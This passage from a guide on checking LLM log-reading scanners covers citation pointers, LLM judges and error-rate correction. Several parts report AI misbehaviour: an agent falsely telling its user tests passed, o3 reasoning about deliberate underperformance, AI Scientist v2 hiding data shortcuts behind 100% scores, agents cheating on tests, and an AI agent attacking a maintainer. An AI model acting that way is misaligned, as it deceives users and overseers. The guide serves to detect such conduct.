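The benchmark also shows why "cannot check" needs its own label. The test excerpts contained 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Similarly, a missing log is not evidence that a quotation is either genuine or fabricated.

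The synonym swaps kept the meaning of each quotation, so GPT-5's 95.2% doesn't measure how often it would notice a dropped "not". The benchmark also turned up misquotations that nobody had planted, in original briefs dating from 2012 to 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. One brief had "jurisdiction over all" where the court had written "jurisdiction of all".

### What to do after a failed match

Once a reviewer has ruled out a false alarm, there are three ways to repair the report:

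1. **Find the real passage.** In the version of the log 137 example where the orchestrator put quotation marks around a paraphrase, the reviewer should print the agent's own words instead. That also restores "pretty sure" and "should".
2. **Paraphrase without quotation marks.** If the real passage is too long or unclear to quote, the report can say that the agent in log 137 believed the test suite had passed. The paraphrase still needs a passage in the log behind it.
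3. **Delete the quotation.** If nothing in the log resembles it, there is nothing to repair. The reviewer should also check whether the subagent was right to flag the log.

Asking the model to correct its own quotation is risky unless the log is in its context, because it would otherwise have to guess the wording again. Any replacement needs the same search.

A program can also find which agent introduced an error by checking the quotations in both the subagent's message and the final report. If a quotation passes in the message but fails in the report, the orchestrator changed it. Xu and colleagues likewise checked the quotations from each stage of their pipeline separately to find which stage introduced an error.

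If most of a subagent's quotations aren't in the raw log, it may never have had the text. Xu and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, legal questions with and without the relevant statute. The share of its quotations with no match rose from 21.1% with the statute to 96.7% without it. The model also produced more than three times as many quotations when it lacked the statute. The researcher should check whether the subagent opened the logs and then run it again, rather than repair the report one quotation at a time.

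## Having the model cite a location while a program copies the text

Searching the raw log catches a false quotation after a model has typed it, while another design keeps the model from typing quotations at all. A program numbers the messages or sentences in the log. The model returns the numbers of the passages it relies on, which serve as pointers, and the program copies those passages into the report. The model still chooses the evidence but can't change its wording.

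### One request and its response

In the version of the log 137 example where the agent hedged, message 212 has two sentences. Before sending the log to the subagent, the program labels each one:

```
[212.1] Pretty sure I ran the suite and it was green.
[212.2] Should be fine to merge.
```

The request contains the whole log, numbered in this way, and asks whether the agent told its user that the tests had passed and which sentences show it. The subagent returns only a verdict and a pointer:

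```
{"log": 137, "claimed_tests_passed": true, "evidence": ["212.1"]}
```

The program checks that log 137 has a sentence 212.1 and that the agent wrote it. It then copies the sentence into the report, which reads: The agent in log 137 wrote, "Pretty sure I ran the suite and it was green." The quotation keeps the words "pretty sure" because no model retyped it.

It is safer to keep the pointer in every message and draft, and have the program replace it with the text only when the report is finished. If the program puts the text into the subagent's message, the orchestrator may retype it in the final report and introduce an error.

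Models seldom cite nonexistent sources. In the veterinary study by Kartáč and colleagues, no model invented more than 2% of its source numbers, not even the one that copied least accurately. However, the models had at most ten articles to choose from for each question, while a long log has thousands of sentences.

A wrong location is harder to notice when the model gives only a pointer, because the program prints whatever text is there and the model has typed no quotation to compare it with. In a pointer-only system, each excerpt that DeepSeek V3.2 copied exactly but placed on the wrong lines would have become a genuine quotation of the wrong text. One safeguard is to have the subagent also return the first few words of the sentence. The program compares them with the log and sends any mismatch to a reviewer, but never prints the typed words.

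### Message numbers in Inspect Scout and at CAISI

Inspect Scout is an open-source library for analysing agent logs. Its standard language-model scanner, documented in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, labels messages [M1], [M2] and so on. The model is prompted to explain its assessment, cite the labels of the messages it refers to, and then answer the question.

In the documentation's example, a user wants help breaking into a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant declines. The scanning model explains that the assistant refused in [M2] and answers "yes". The program then turns [M2] into a link to the original message, using its permanent 22-character identifier. The model has to copy only the short label, which should reduce errors, since Manglik and colleagues found fewer references to nonexistent logs when identifiers were short.

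The permanent identifier is also needed because the labels depend on what the program showed the model. Scout leaves out system messages (the developer's standing instructions to the agent) by default, so the same message can have a different label in a scan that includes them.

The model still writes the explanation in its own words. In the example, the assistant had written that hacking into someone's network "without permission is illegal and unethical". In the explanation, the model wrote that hacking is "both illegal and unethical" and left out the part about permission. The change is harmless here, but anyone who put quotation marks around the explanation would misquote the assistant. The report should quote the linked message instead.

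According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, Scout splits a log that is too long for the model into segments that fill at most 80% of the available context, and scans each one separately. The numbering continues across segments, so every label still identifies a single message. For free-text answers, a language model merges the segments' results by default, which adds another summary between the log and the reader.

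CAISI has reviewer models cite message numbers when they look for agents that cheat on its tests. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three models read each transcript alongside a list of known ways to cheat and information about the intended solution. With each score, they return a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. A program combines the scores, and CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5. Reviewers could agree on a score while citing different messages, so a person checking a detection should also compare the message numbers.

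### Citing smaller passages

A message number is enough when the message is short, but if the message is 500 lines of tool output, the reader still has to search it. *LongCite* (2024) addressed this problem for long documents by numbering the sentences and letting the model cite one sentence or a range. Earlier systems cited fixed blocks of text, which often cut sentences in half. *SelfCite* (2025) used the same benchmark as *LongCite*, which also tracks the average length of a citation. Length matters because a model could include the right evidence simply by citing half the document.

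A pointer can also stand for a value. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), a model describing a data table writes a field name, such as `visitor.city`, and a program replaces it with "Portland". In a log-reading system, the orchestrator could write the field name for a count and the program would insert 61, so no agent would retype the number.

In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of having models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines. In one, the prompt told the model to return only verbatim sentences. In the other, the model returned line numbers and a program retrieved the lines. The table compares the answers word by word with reference answers.

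| Guidelines and model | Method | Average length (words) | Share of the answer's words found in the reference | Share of the reference's words found in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hospital guidelines, GPT-OSS-120B | Copying | 45 | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| | Line numbers | 109 | 53.8% | 94.1% |
| Long national guidelines, GPT-5 mini | Copying | 69 | 58.6% | 89.1% |
| | Line numbers | 441 | 14.7% | 94.3% |

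With line numbers, the models found more of the needed text but also included much more unneeded text. For the long guidelines, GPT-5 mini selected about sixteen times as much text as necessary, since the reference answers averaged 28 words. A likely reason is that citing another line adds almost nothing to the model's output, whereas quoting another sentence requires writing it out.

Ive and colleagues conclude that line selection is the best method overall, because omissions are dangerous in medicine. Three clinicians reviewed GPT-OSS-120B's line-number answers to 96 questions on the short guidelines. They found no major omissions and rated 62.5% of the answers "just right", though 29% contained unnecessary material. They did not rate the copied answers. The word-overlap scores also don't count misquotations, so the comparison measures the drawbacks of line numbers better than the benefit.

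The program also needs a rule for line numbers that don't exist. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) describes an editing system in which the model names the lines to keep and a program pastes them in. If a range runs past the end of the document, the program can report an error, or it can shorten the range and issue a warning. Reporting an error is better for quotations, because the model never selected the shortened passage.

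Pointers can also repair quotations that a model has already typed. *WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) uses a judge to evaluate 3D worlds that language models write as code. The judge has to quote the lines that create each required feature, and a program checks that those lines are in the file. Before Bakshi added this check, the judge had given credit for a plausible line of code about palm trees that was not in the file. Some genuine quotations also failed the check because the judge had joined separate lines or shortened them with an ellipsis. Bakshi kept the matching rule just as strict and repaired these quotations by having a model pick line numbers from a numbered part of the file. The program then rebuilds the quotation from those lines.

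In the reverse direction, a program can usually find the location of a quotation the model typed, but not always. *Reading Decisions Before Spans* (2026) tested this with a model that looks for errors in the work of coding agents. When the model completed its report, the program found a valid location for 874 of the model's 875 alarms. When the model stopped after its first quotation, which roughly halved the running time, the program found one for 861.

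### Citation features in commercial interfaces

Some companies build pointers into their model APIs. Willison credits an earlier version of the pattern to Matt Yeung, who called it "Deterministic Quoting".

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a system that splits a plain text document into sentences, which the model cites in an internal format. A program then converts each citation into a character range and extracts the text, so the model doesn't have to count characters or retype the sentence. If the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the question is about the grass, the response contains the answer "green", the range 0 to 20 and the first sentence.

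For transcripts, Anthropic suggests supplying the text in blocks, which the system does not split further. A developer could make each message a block, or each sentence if the messages are long. For PDF files, the location is only a page range, but the response also includes the cited text.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed that every citation would point to a valid place in the documents. But Anthropic does not guarantee a citation for every field a developer requests, and warns that a prompt demanding only JSON may produce few citations or none. This is inconvenient for an orchestrator, which often needs structured data. As a workaround, Anthropic suggests requesting one line per field and having a program assemble the data afterwards. The feature is also unavailable in Managed Agents, another of Anthropic's interfaces.

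The published evidence for the feature's benefits is thin. Anthropic (2025) reported in its announcement that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% in internal evaluations. Endex, a customer that makes an agent for financial firms, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. Neither company explained how it measured its figure, and Endex's combines invented sources with formatting errors.

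### Limiting generation to the source's words

A program can also let the model write the quotation but restrict its choice of words. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system that uses this method. The model writes a claim, the title of a document and a quotation, each between special markers. Inside the quotation, the program allows only tokens that continue a passage in that document. If the source reads "the change is small and the tests should pass" and the model has written "the change is small and the tests", the model can't write "will" next.

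The restriction guarantees that every quotation is verbatim. Without it, the largest GopherCite model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time, even after training on examples of good quotations.

The restriction doesn't ensure that the model copies the right passage. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar rule on three small open models that had to reproduce a specified passage in full. The rule raised exact copying of code from 76.9% to 89.4%, but made almost no difference for scientific articles or random keys. Exact copying of contract clauses, which had to appear inside JSON strings, fell from 13.7% to zero. Across all four tasks, exact copying averaged 51.6% with the rule and 51.9% without it. The main difficulty was identifying where the passage should start and stop.

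Their own method, CopyGen, raised the average to 70.3%. It adds small trained components that determine when to begin copying and propose how much to copy. The program then checks the proposed passage one token at a time and keeps everything before the first token that fails. Because many tokens can pass in one step, generation was about fifteen times faster. CopyGen does not guarantee exact wording, because the model goes back to choosing one token at a time if the check rejects the whole passage. It also needs access to the model's internal state, so it suits open models.

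The methods differ in what the program can enforce:

| Method | What the model returns | What the program can enforce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message number | A label such as [M212] | The message exists and has the stated speaker | The reader may not find the relevant sentence |
| Sentence or line range | 212.1, or 212.1 to 212.2 | The printed text is exact | The range may be too long, too short or in the wrong place |
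| Commercial citation feature | An answer with citations attached | The cited text comes from the document | The model may leave a claim without a citation |
| Restricted generation | The quotation itself | The quoted words occur in the source | The same words may occur in several places |

### An instruction is not a constraint

Telling a model to quote exactly makes a verbatim quotation more likely but doesn't guarantee one. When McCammon asked GPT-5 for the last three sentences of a speaker's passage, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. In one failure, it joined pieces of the transcript that were not next to each other.

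The model can also ignore a request for message numbers. Scout's prompt asks for labels, but if the model leaves them out, the program has nothing to link. To enforce the request, the program has to reject any finding without a valid pointer and either ask again or mark the finding as unsupported. Even then, the program checks only that the pointer is valid, so a model that would otherwise have invented a quotation may point to an irrelevant sentence instead.

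That is still an improvement, because a reviewer can read the cited sentence and see that it is irrelevant, whereas an invented quotation can look convincing until someone searches for it.

### Whether citing sections reduces false reports

In their April 2026 guide to log analysis, Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners sometimes report content that is clearly absent from the log. They advise making scanners cite the relevant sections, for example by line number, and say this "helps reduce these false claims" and makes human review easier. They give no figure for the reduction. They present their scanner design advice as considerations rather than universal rules, and call for systematic research into some of it.

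The advice is plausible, since a model that has to name a line may look for one before it answers. But nobody appears to have measured the effect on agent logs.

The closest measurement comes from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study of an LLM judge that looks for errors in answers based on supplied documents. When the judge had to cite numbered source sentences for every complaint, its false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, or about 14%. The share of real errors it found fell by only half a percentage point.

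The result supports the guide's advice, but Kumar and colleagues counted false complaints about an answer, while Dubois and colleagues were concerned with false reports of what a log contains. Kumar and colleagues also introduced the numbering and the citation requirement at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. Most of the false complaints remained even with citations.

### What a valid pointer leaves open

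**The passage may not support the claim.** Bakshi tested this by removing features from a 3D world. For three of them (cacti, mangroves and palms), the code stayed in the file but no longer ran. A judge that read only the code still gave all three full credit, because it could quote real lines that would have drawn them. A subagent reading agent logs could easily make the same mistake by citing the message in which an agent wrote a test script as evidence that the agent ran it.

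Restricting what a model can cite may even make this problem worse. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models could usually cite the right document but had difficulty finding the exact passage. Its constrained method and another that added citations after the answer were better at identifying evidence, but their citations matched the accompanying claims less closely in meaning.

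**The cited range may be misleading.** Suppose an agent writes, "The test run crashed before it finished. Every test that did run passed." If the model cites only the second sentence, the program copies it exactly but leaves out the crash. Such omissions are easier when the model can cite smaller units, since a character range can begin after the word "not". A program can reduce the risk by accepting only whole sentences and showing the reviewer the full message with the cited part highlighted.

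**The model may have missed the evidence.** A subagent can't cite a message the program left out, such as a system message under Scout's default setting. It may also overlook a message it was shown. Willison notes that developers who use Anthropic's feature still have to find and supply the relevant documents. If a subagent cites one message that supports a claim but overlooks a later one that contradicts it, the finding is wrong even though the pointer is valid.

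Some evidence has no location for the model to cite. For example, no single message in log 137 can show that the agent never ran the tests.

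## Checking whether the evidence supports the claim and the pattern

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, a telephone agent that handles utility bills tells a caller, "your payment is recorded". A report could quote this sentence exactly, cite the right message and still mislead its readers, because only the tool calls show whether the agent recorded a payment. Another model played the callers, and it could hear the agents but not see their actions. In 1,122 of the 2,072 calls (54.2%) where the caller declared its goal met, the agent had failed at least one of the test's requirements. Some of these failures may not have involved a false assurance, since an agent also failed if it left out a required figure.

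An agent's written reasoning can mislead in the same way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list two cases from tests of OpenAI's o3. In one, the model reasoned that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly" to avoid a penalty, which they class as deliberate underperformance. In the other, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. A quotation from the second run's reasoning would prove only that o3 considered underperforming.

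### How an LLM judge tests support

An LLM judge receives a claim and some evidence, and returns a verdict. Suppose a report claims that the agent in log 137 never ran the tests but told its user they had passed, and quotes "Pretty sure I ran the suite and it was green." The right verdict depends on what else the judge is given.

| What the judge sees | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| The quoted sentence alone | Partly supported, since nothing shows whether the tests ran |
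| The sentence and all the tool calls, none of which ran the tests | Fully supported |
| The sentence and all the tool calls, including an earlier run of the full suite | Contradicted |
| The sentence and only some of the tool calls | Cannot tell |

A program should select the tool calls that the judge reviews. If the subagent that made the claim also picks the evidence, it can leave out a test run that contradicts the claim.

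The program can also split the claim in two. It searches the tool calls for the test command, which needs no language model, and asks the judge only whether the agent said the tests had passed. *VAmoS Part Deux* describes a verifier with a similarly narrow task. Each check specified the value to look for, the allowed error, the topic and the part of the call to read.

Checking a claim against logs requires a "cannot tell" verdict in addition to the verdicts in Zhang and colleagues' clinical test, because logs are often incomplete. Yes-or-no verdicts are easier to count, but a "no" could mean either that the log contradicts the claim or that the log doesn't mention it.

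Model judges seem to agree with people more often when the question is clear-cut. Dubois and colleagues had a model sort logs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and 99.0% of its labels matched a researcher's. Kirgis and colleagues gave models the harder question of whether an agent had failed a customer-service task through its own fault or because the task was faulty. GPT-5 agreed with their manual review on 36 of 50 tasks (72%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 (80%). A separate manual review by Amazon agreed with theirs on 41 (82%), so Sonnet came about as close to their judgment as another group of people did.

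### Working links and unsupported facts

In the clinical test, 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a verbatim quotation but only 37.1% had full support. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar gap in web research. They had 14 models write reports with linked sources. A program then extracted each sentence with its citations, fetched the cited pages and put every pair of sentence and page through three tests:

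1. **Working link.** The page opens. This test needs no language model.
2. **Relevance.** An LLM judge reads the sentence and up to 5,000 characters of the page, and decides whether they concern the same topic.
3. **Factual accuracy.** An LLM judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence passes if the page supports it or is consistent with it. It fails if the page contradicts it or lacks the information, or if the judge is uncertain.

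The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Working link | Relevance | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
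| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's citations all linked to working pages, and nearly all of those pages were on the right topic. But more than half of the sentences failed when checked against the pages they cited.

That doesn't mean more than half were false, because a sentence also fails if the page doesn't address its claim. Two features of the method may also make the accuracy scores too low. A citation at the end of a passage counts for every uncited sentence before it, even if the writer meant it only for the last one. The judge also tests each page separately, so a sentence that needs two pages to support it could fail on both.

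The evidence about the judge is limited. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand to calibrate it, but don't give a rate of agreement. They also describe 130 research questions, although published success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions and would fit 30.

They then varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual accuracy fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Reports based on two tool calls probably contained few citations, so the starting figures are uncertain, but both models had already declined well before 150. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. A subagent that reads 200 logs before it writes anything could have the same problem.

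### Validating a pattern claim

"61 of 200 logs" is a claim about every log, including the 139 that the subagent did not flag. Checking it starts with a written rule that two people could apply and get the same answer. For the constructed example, the rule might be:

1. If the agent never tells its user that the tests passed, label the log "no". A hedged statement such as "pretty sure it was green" counts as telling.
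2. If any tool calls are missing from the log, label it "cannot tell".
3. If a run of the full test suite finished before the agent's statement, label the log "no". A run of only some tests doesn't count.
4. Otherwise label it "yes" and record the message number.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, reading example logs to see what could make it ambiguous, and narrowing it step by step into conditions like these.

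The amount of validation needed depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues note that a few confirmed incidents may be enough to show that coding agents sometimes delete databases, so the scanner should mainly avoid missing any. A claim about how often something happens needs estimates of both missed incidents and false alarms.

To get that estimate, a researcher runs the scanner, labels a sample of logs by hand and compares the two sets of labels. Dubois and colleagues advise that the people labelling should not see the scanner's answers or know what result the researcher expects. The sample should cover every category the scanner uses, as well as logs that it did not flag. It should also be held out, meaning that nobody used those logs to write or improve the rule. (Its size is a separate question.)

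If someone labelled all 200 logs in the constructed example, the comparison would look like this:

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 54 | 7 | 61 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 133 | 139 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Precision is the share of flagged logs that contain the behaviour, here 54 of 61, or 89%. Recall is the share of logs with the behaviour that the scanner flagged, here 54 of 60, or 90%. Overall agreement with a person's labels is less informative, especially for rare behaviours. If only 6 of the 200 logs contained a false claim, a scanner that flagged nothing would still match the person's labels on 97% of the logs.

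Reading only the flagged logs can make the count less accurate. A careful reviewer who read all 61 would remove the seven false alarms and report 54, which is further from the true count of 60 than the subagent's original count. The six missing cases are in logs the scanner did not flag, so the reviewer has to read some of those too.

A program should also recount the total from the labels, after confirming that each of the 200 logs has exactly one.

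Validation can improve a rule, as it did for Dubois and colleagues' refusal scanner. Their first definition of an indirect refusal did not cover agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable. They noticed the gap while reviewing the validation results, added these cases to the definition and ran the scanner again on the same validation set. A score from that second run would probably be too favourable, because they had used those logs to fix the rule.

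Before the change, the scanner detected refusals with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.998 out of 1. But it is unclear which model produced that score, because Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and attribute the result to Sonnet 4 in the next. They also advise revalidating whenever the model changes.

### Correcting the count

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting a scanner's total with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula uses the scanner's sensitivity (its recall) and its specificity, which is the share of behaviour-free logs that the scanner clears.

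Let *θ* be the true share of logs with the behaviour and *p* the share that the scanner flags. The flagged logs are the ones it flags correctly plus the ones it flags by mistake:

*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the constructed example, the scanner flags 61 of 200 logs, or 0.305, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95:

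*θ* = (0.305 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.255 ÷ 0.85 = 0.30

The result is 60 logs, the true number. The formula works only if the scanner does better than guessing, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

In practice, the researcher has to estimate both rates from hand-labelled logs, which adds uncertainty. Suppose they come from 80 other logs, 40 with the behaviour and 40 without. If the 200 logs are treated as a sample of how these agents behave in general, a formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 40%. The corrected figure of 30% is right, but the evidence would also fit a much lower or higher rate.

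When the behaviour is rare, small changes in the scanner's specificity have a large effect on the corrected count. If the scanner flags 15 of 200 logs, the formula gives about 6 true cases at a specificity of 95% and about 1 at 93%. Below 92.5% the result is negative, and Lee and colleagues' method would set it to zero.

The choice of logs to label can also make the corrected rate wrong. Suppose a researcher labels 30 flagged and 30 unflagged logs from the example. On average, 26.6 of the flagged logs and 1.3 of the unflagged ones would contain the behaviour. Those 60 logs would give an apparent sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 89% and a corrected rate of 23%. These figures are off because flagged logs make up half of the sample but less than a third of the full set. Scaling each group to its real size fixes the error, giving 54 logs with the behaviour among the 61 flagged (26.6/30 ×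 61) and 6 among the 139 unflagged (1.3/30 × 139).

Comparing two agents requires separate error rates. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example with the same sensitivity and specificity as here. One system's true pass rate is two percentage points higher than the other's, but the judge is three points less sensitive to the better system's successes. The judge then scores the better system 0.25 points lower. A similar distortion could occur in log reading if one agent hedges its claims more than another and the scanner misses hedged claims more often than unhedged ones.

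None of these rates can come from the scanner's own output. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), answering any question about the judge itself requires trusted labels or, if the question is about its sensitivity to wording, several phrasings of the instruction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that a report with a corrected figure also give the correction method, the number of hand-labelled cases and both error rates, with confidence intervals.

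### Finding flaws with and without the logs

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much logs help a checker in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. Some of those papers left out facts that were visible in the logs and code.

Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test dataset, so a sound method could score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.

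They then built a detector from Gemini 2.5 Flash and gave it 200 projects for each of four flaws. Half the projects contained the flaw. The detector received either the final paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
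| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

(The last column gives the share of sound projects that the detector flagged.)

Guessing would be right half the time, so the papers alone gave the detector almost no useful information. Adding logs and code raised the share of real flaws it caught from 47.0% to 78.3%. The test does not separate the effect of the logs from that of the code.

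The flaws may also have been easier to find than natural ones. The systems rarely or never trained on test data or misused metrics on their own, so Luo and colleagues inserted those flaws by hand. When the flaw was training on test data, they also edited the logs to match.

A false-alarm rate of 30% is too high to rely on the detector alone. If one project in ten had a flaw, fewer than a quarter of the projects it flagged would really have one. The logs made detection possible, but someone would still have to check each result.

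### Faulty tasks in an airline test

Kirgis and colleagues combined model judges with manual checks. They examined logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on τ-Bench Airline. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent follows a written policy to help a simulated airline customer, looking up and changing bookings in a database.

The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that the more capable agents failed more often than the less capable ones, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then acted as judges, reading logs of failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key. Under the written rule, a judge could blame the task only if the agent had followed the policy, reasonably done what the customer asked and failed because of a specific fault in the task. The judges also had to cite evidence from the log. Finally,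 the researchers checked every task by hand.

They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one of the last eight, the seat-upgrade tool changed the price but not the cabin.

The usual score for this test is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average across the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents almost never completed a faulty task all five times. This is partly because the researchers looked for faults where agents had failed, so they would have been less likely to notice a task that wrongly passed every agent.

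The manual check mattered as much as the logs. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, of which the researchers confirmed 23, and Sonnet flagged 33, of which they confirmed 24. Both judges missed few faulty tasks, but if the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have reported that 70% of the test was faulty instead of 50%.

Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. Sonnet flagged nine tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, but Amazon's reviewers found fault with four of them. The precision figures therefore depend partly on whose manual review is the reference.

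### Whether a model can check a model

An LLM judge may be no more trustworthy than a subagent at describing a log, and checking each judge with another model could go on forever. Kirgis and colleagues consider this objection, and also the objection that repeatedly reading long logs is expensive. They reply that a judge has an easier job than an agent, because it looks for one specified behaviour in a fixed record, while an agent has to act coherently over thousands of steps. They claim only that judges provide useful information at a reasonable cost, not that judges are reliable enough to settle the matter.

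The reply is convincing for narrow questions, such as whether an agent refused. It is weaker for questions that need interpretation, since GPT-5 wrongly blamed 12 of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered sound. It also compares judging with acting, but a log-reading subagent doesn't act in that sense. It reads a fixed record, as the judge does, so the judge's advantage has to come from a narrower question and a shorter passage.

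A judge also needs to see different evidence than the writer saw. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that reviewer agents often see the same material as the agent that wrote the report, so they check whether the report is consistent and miss earlier mistakes. They describe an AI-written paper about reducing the computation needed to train a model. The experiment increased both accuracy and computation, but the paper presented the result as improved efficiency. A reviewer that compared the paper only with the accuracy results would have found no problem.

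Different models tend to make the same mistakes, even with the right evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges each err on 8% of cases, this correlation means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

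Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

For three judges this gives 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, so three frontier models that agree provide little more independent evidence than one.

Using frontier models from different companies did not help in this test. Their average correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between models from the same developer, but both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Adding five small open models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies.

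These results come from choosing between responses, so the numbers may differ for log reading. The airline test provides a little direct evidence. GPT-5 also raised at least six of Sonnet's nine apparent false alarms, and chance alone would have produced an overlap of about four.

Models can make the same error without having the same weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the two kinds repeated many of each other's errors, even when the language models used more reasoning. Similar training or overly literal reading could explain this, but so could unwritten conventions or disagreement among the human raters. If the rule is unclear or the human label is wrong, every judge can appear to make the same mistake.

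The chain of checks can end with evidence that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. For log 137, that evidence is the list of tool calls, which a program can search for the test command. For questions a program can't settle, such as whether "pretty sure" amounts to telling the user, the evidence is a sample that people have labelled. People also disagree about such cases, so Dubois and colleagues recommend using several raters for subjective questions and clarifying the rule where the raters' disagreements reveal an ambiguity.

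## Checks before publication and how many quotations to verify

In 2026, a technology site, a national newspaper and a book publisher each published quotations that an AI tool had invented or reworded. All three had editors, but outsiders noticed the errors first.

### Three failures in print

On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an AI agent, which had apparently responded with a blog post attacking him. The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reprints one of them, a remark about how hard it will become to tell human intent from machine output.

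*Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, by Harrison Dupré, cites a statement by Benj Edwards, one of the Ars Technica story's two authors. Edwards said he was working with a fever and tried an experimental tool, based on Claude Code, to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for an outline. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him find out why. During that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into the story as a quotation.

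In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed at a different cause: his blog blocks AI agents, so a chatbot that couldn't open the page may have made up something plausible. Both accounts could be partly right, because Edwards's statement doesn't explain why the first tool failed. In either case, opening the blog and searching for one of the quoted sentences would have shown that the quotations were false. Nobody from Ars Technica had contacted Shambaugh, who found the false quotations when he read the story.

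Ars Technica withdrew the article that same Friday. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) says the site had spent years covering the risks of relying on AI and already had a written policy on them. A review of the site's recent work found no other cases. Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

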